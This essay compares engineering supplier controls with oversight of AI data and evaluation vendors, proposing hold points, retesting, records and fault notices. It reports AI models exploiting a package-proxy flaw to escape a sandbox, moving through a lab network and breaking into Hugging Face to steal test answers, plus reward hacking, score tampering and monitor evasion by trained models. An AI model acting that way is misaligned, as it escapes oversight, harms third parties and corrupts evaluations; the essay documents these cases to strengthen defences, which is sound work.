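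*Analyzing Boeing’s Supply Chain, Quality Control, and Certification Issues* (Walvekar, Al Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) blames outsourcing for many of Boeing's troubles. It applies transaction cost economics, which compares the cost of doing work inside a firm with the cost of buying it and policing the contract. CALCE, the University of Maryland centre where two of the authors work, summarises the argument in *Lessons from Boeing’s 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026). Handing safety-critical structures to firms around the world made the work harder to coordinate and gave suppliers room to act in their own interest. Boeing supervised them lightly, while the FAA let Boeing do more of its own certification. The results included out-of-specification materials and gaps in fuselages. The paper calls for manufacturers to keep critical components under much tighter control.

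This is plausible and fits several of the cases in the table. The Hyatt's engineers could not have misunderstood a fabricator if they had employed it, and a single organisation would have been less likely to use two systems of units. The study can explain how outsourcing went wrong at Boeing, but because it concentrates on one aircraft programme, it cannot establish that firms that outsource more have more accidents. The FAA's review of the same aircraft, by a team that was half Boeing employees, concluded that the use of suppliers had not directly caused the faults it examined.

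The table doesn't settle the question either, because almost every case in it involves a contractor. A fair test would compare the same work done by employees and by contractors. Even then, a higher accident rate among contractors might only mean that firms hire them for the more dangerous jobs.

Failures by in-house staff are better evidence that outsourcing is not a complete explanation. Boeing's own staff left out the bolts, and Perkin-Elmer's own staff misplaced the lens. In AI, the clearest counterexample is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing itself (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that fetches and stores copies of them. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to escape their restricted environment. They then moved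 through OpenAI's research network, gaining more privileges, until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and broke in to get them.

An outside supplier makes Artifactory, but OpenAI chose and ran it, and the models still had to cross OpenAI's own network to get online. Even in-house tests rely on suppliers, because developers cannot build every program they use.

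Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent in-house evaluations and found various misconfigurations that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Bringing Irregular's work in-house would have removed the misunderstanding between the two firms, but it might well have left the network fault in place. Anthropic would also have lost an outside view of the model.

Outsourcing therefore seems to make two of the six causes more likely: tasks that nobody owns and interfaces that nobody verifies. It also makes the other four harder for the customer to see. A developer that stops using vendors still has to check its instruments, keep records and test its networks.

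### Written agreements and hold points

Six controls from engineering could carry over to data and evaluation vendors.

| Control | What to inspect at a data vendor | What to inspect at an evaluation vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Written interface agreement | Version of the guidelines, borderline examples, rules on chatbots | Prompt, network access, targets, safeguards switched off |
| Hold point | A trial batch, before the main order | Results of the connection and escape tests, before the run |
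| Retest by the buyer | A random sample of labels or tasks | A sample of exercises, repeated on the developer's computers |
| Configuration record | Who made each item, when and under which guidelines | Version of the environment, network rules, model and dates |
| Notice to every client | Faulty guidelines, or a worker caught faking answers | A fault in any shared environment |
| Right to tracing | Which delivered items the fault affected | Which past runs the fault affected |

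Engineers from both firms might need an hour or two per scenario to write an agreement for a cyber test, and less when they reuse one. For labelling work, each side could label the same few dozen borderline items before the main order, then discuss the ones they labelled differently. This takes less work than relabelling a whole dataset.

So far the developers and vendors have mostly announced plans. Irregular intends to write down each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, credential handling and stop conditions.

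Anthropic has gone further with its training environments. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. It also found that misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. Every environment and its scoring must now meet an agreed specification. Anthropic does not say how many of the environments came from vendors, but a developer could require the same of any environment it buys.

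An agreement is not enough, since the Mars mission also had a correct specification. At a hold point, someone must confirm that the work matches the specification. For an evaluation vendor, the inspector would check the results of the connection test and of the trial in which the model itself tries to escape. A signature that took two hours to obtain would add about 3 to 4% to a job of 48 to 72 hours.

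Irregular's latest explanation strengthens the case for inspecting the network before a run. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. An inspection can find that kind of mismatch between plan and network. Lahav blamed human error and time pressure and called the fix "very straightforward". By his account it took less than a day, yet the faulty tests had gone unnoticed since January, so almost all of the delay was in finding the problem.

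Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests by the end of August, but its new conditions do not create a hold point because vendors still verify their own networks.

Anthropic uses something like a full hold point for its training environments. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for faults such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Each one had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could return to training. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A developer could reduce this risk by having a second person approve each dismissal, preferably someone who is not waiting to use the environment.

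The US government recommends hold points in general terms. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced AI agents. One, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to start or resume a run only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart any agents. This second practice is more useful because an inspector can confirm that a shutdown mechanism works, whereas leaders can be satisfied with the risk without checking the controls.

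### Retesting what vendors deliver

Retesting costs more than the other controls because it needs skilled people. Suppose a developer buys 2,000 expert-written tasks and has its own specialists redo a random 100 of them without seeing the vendor's answers. At an hour each, that takes 100 hours of specialist time. If five of the 100 are faulty, the share of faulty tasks in the whole order is probably between about 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but it is enough to decide whether to accept the order or have the vendor recheck everything.

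The damage from bad training environments seems large enough to justify the expense. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that let it cheat on the scoring. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not behave as badly.

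Another AI model simulated the results of every action in the experiment, so the trained model might behave differently in a real network. The experiment also concentrated the bad environments on purpose, and a few among thousands of good ones may do much less harm. But Anthropic found faults in over 10% of its main training mix. A developer that buys environments should probably try to cheat each one before training on it, and software can do much of this testing.

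Some developers already retest data. Anthropic automatically reviews its environments before and during training, and OpenAI audited two public coding test sets, though only after it had recommended them. Retesting an evaluation vendor's work is less common. Anthropic reran parts of Irregular's exercises after the incidents, but it did so to understand its models' behaviour rather than to check the vendor's results.

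A developer could routinely repeat a few exercises on its own computers and compare the scores. This would uncover a broken exercise or an unreliable scoring program. The developer would still need the connection test, because its own copy would run on a different network and would probably not reveal an open network at the vendor.

### Records, notices and tracing

According to SC Media's commentary on testing contracts, the record of each run should include the version of the test environment, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the vendor shared the environment between customers, the dates, and a reference to the stored evidence. Software can record all this when a run starts, so it should cost little once a vendor has set up the system. Storing full transcripts costs more, and the parties have to agree how long to keep them. Boeing, for example,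 lost its security video after 30 days, long before anyone wanted to see it.

The software has to test which settings are actually in force and record the result. A record copied from the intended settings would have described Irregular's network as sealed when it was not.

Anthropic does not ask for such a record in its published practices for outside testers. The US agencies come closer by advising organisations to preserve the environments needed for an investigation. For bought data, the equivalent is to label each item with the worker who produced it and the version of the guidelines that applied. The vendor can use code numbers instead of names, since it already holds more personal information than is safe.

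A vendor should also tell a developer about faults it finds during another customer's test. An SC Media commentary for buyers of AI security tests notes that ordinary contracts require notice only of problems in the customer's own project. It proposes that vendors be required to warn every customer whose runs used the faulty configuration. The warning would list the affected runs, the dates, the control that failed, and any evidence the vendor has not yet examined. Limiting the duty to that configuration is sensible, because customers would soon ignore warnings about every small bug.

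Sending such a notice takes the vendor almost no work, but the vendor may lose business or face claims for damages. This gives it a reason to wait, so the contract should require the notice. Irregular warned the affected developers in July, and OpenAI has promised clearer rules on notification, but neither has published a contract that requires such a notice.

A vendor that keeps good records can honour a customer's right to tracing with just a database search. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct months of work from whatever logs survive, and the team that ran the tests may not know who changed the settings. Anthropic could trace its own runs because it held the transcripts and had the resources to search 481 million of them. A small company that buys a test of its AI agent could not do that. SC Media expects more such customers as these tests get cheaper, so the right would probably help them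 more than it helps the large developers.

Tracing would let a developer remove the items in a faulty batch of bought data before training its next model, but the developer can't easily remove their effect from a model it has already trained. Anthropic did something close to that in February, when it noticed that a model in training had learned to try to please an imaginary reviewer. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier saved version, which was possible because it had noticed the problem early. A vendor's warning six months later would be much less useful.

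### Where the comparison with engineering fails

The controls work best with a clear specification. Sapa's metal had to reach a stated strength, and a network is either sealed or not. There is no similar standard for a good answer to a legal question or for a model that is safe to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices that still have to be worked out and could later inform formal standards, but the institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements. An inspector at a hold point can stop a test with an open network, but cannot yet do much about a test that measures the wrong thing, because there is no agreed limit to compare it with.

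A second difference is that an AI model, unlike a strip of aluminium, can act on the equipment that tests it. In OpenAI's July test, the models opened up a restricted environment while the test was running, so an inspection that morning could have correctly passed it. The US agencies advise operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Verification has to begin before a run and continue during it, with monitors that can stop the model and decoys that reveal when it has gone where it should not.

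The inspection itself can be dangerous. If the model escapes during the trial and there is no second barrier, the vendor has caused the incident it was trying to prevent. Anthropic recommends running the trial offline and ideally inside another sealed environment.

Monitoring can also change the product. When Anthropic added software to its training environments to catch escape attempts, it had to design the software so that the model would not learn to avoid detection. A factory part does not learn from being inspected, though the people making it may behave differently when an inspector is present.

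Irregular thinks that using existing safeguards properly could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models improve. Its view of current incidents is convincing because its network needed only a simple correction. The possibility that existing safeguards will become less effective is a reason not to rely too heavily on methods developed for physical engineering.

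AI vendors also have far less time. The Florida reviewer had seven weeks, while Irregular typically has two or three days. People can still inspect the set-up once, have software repeat the check before every run, and stop everything if the check fails. If even this is too slow, a developer can move its release date, an option not available for a Mars mission with a fixed launch window.

The shortage of vendors weakens the buyer's position too. An engineering firm can usually drop a bad supplier, as the US government dropped Sapa. A developer that dropped Irregular would have few replacements with the same experience, and they would probably be busy. Developers that use the same vendor also share its errors. If a scenario is too easy, every developer that uses it gets an inflated score, and agreement between their results is not evidence that the scenario is sound. Developers could reduce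 this problem by occasionally giving each vendor's most important test to a second vendor, preferably one that builds its own scenarios.

Finally, an AI vendor's customers are competitors with secrets to protect. A transcript from an unreleased model reveals what the model can do, whereas Sapa's customers could have compared retests of their aluminium without helping a rival. Irregular wants developers and vendors to agree in advance how to share such evidence, which would at least save them from negotiating during an emergency. Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold a notice about a faulty network, because the notice does not need to name another client or include any of its data.

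The US guidance could reduce some of this secrecy. It asks organisations to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to two government centres, one at NIST and one at the National Security Agency. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If somebody had found Irregular's open connection before any model used it, it would arguably have qualified. The centres could warn other developers about a faulty configuration without naming the firm that reported it. But because reporting is voluntary, a vendor with few competitors and nervous customers may still choose to fix the fault quietly.
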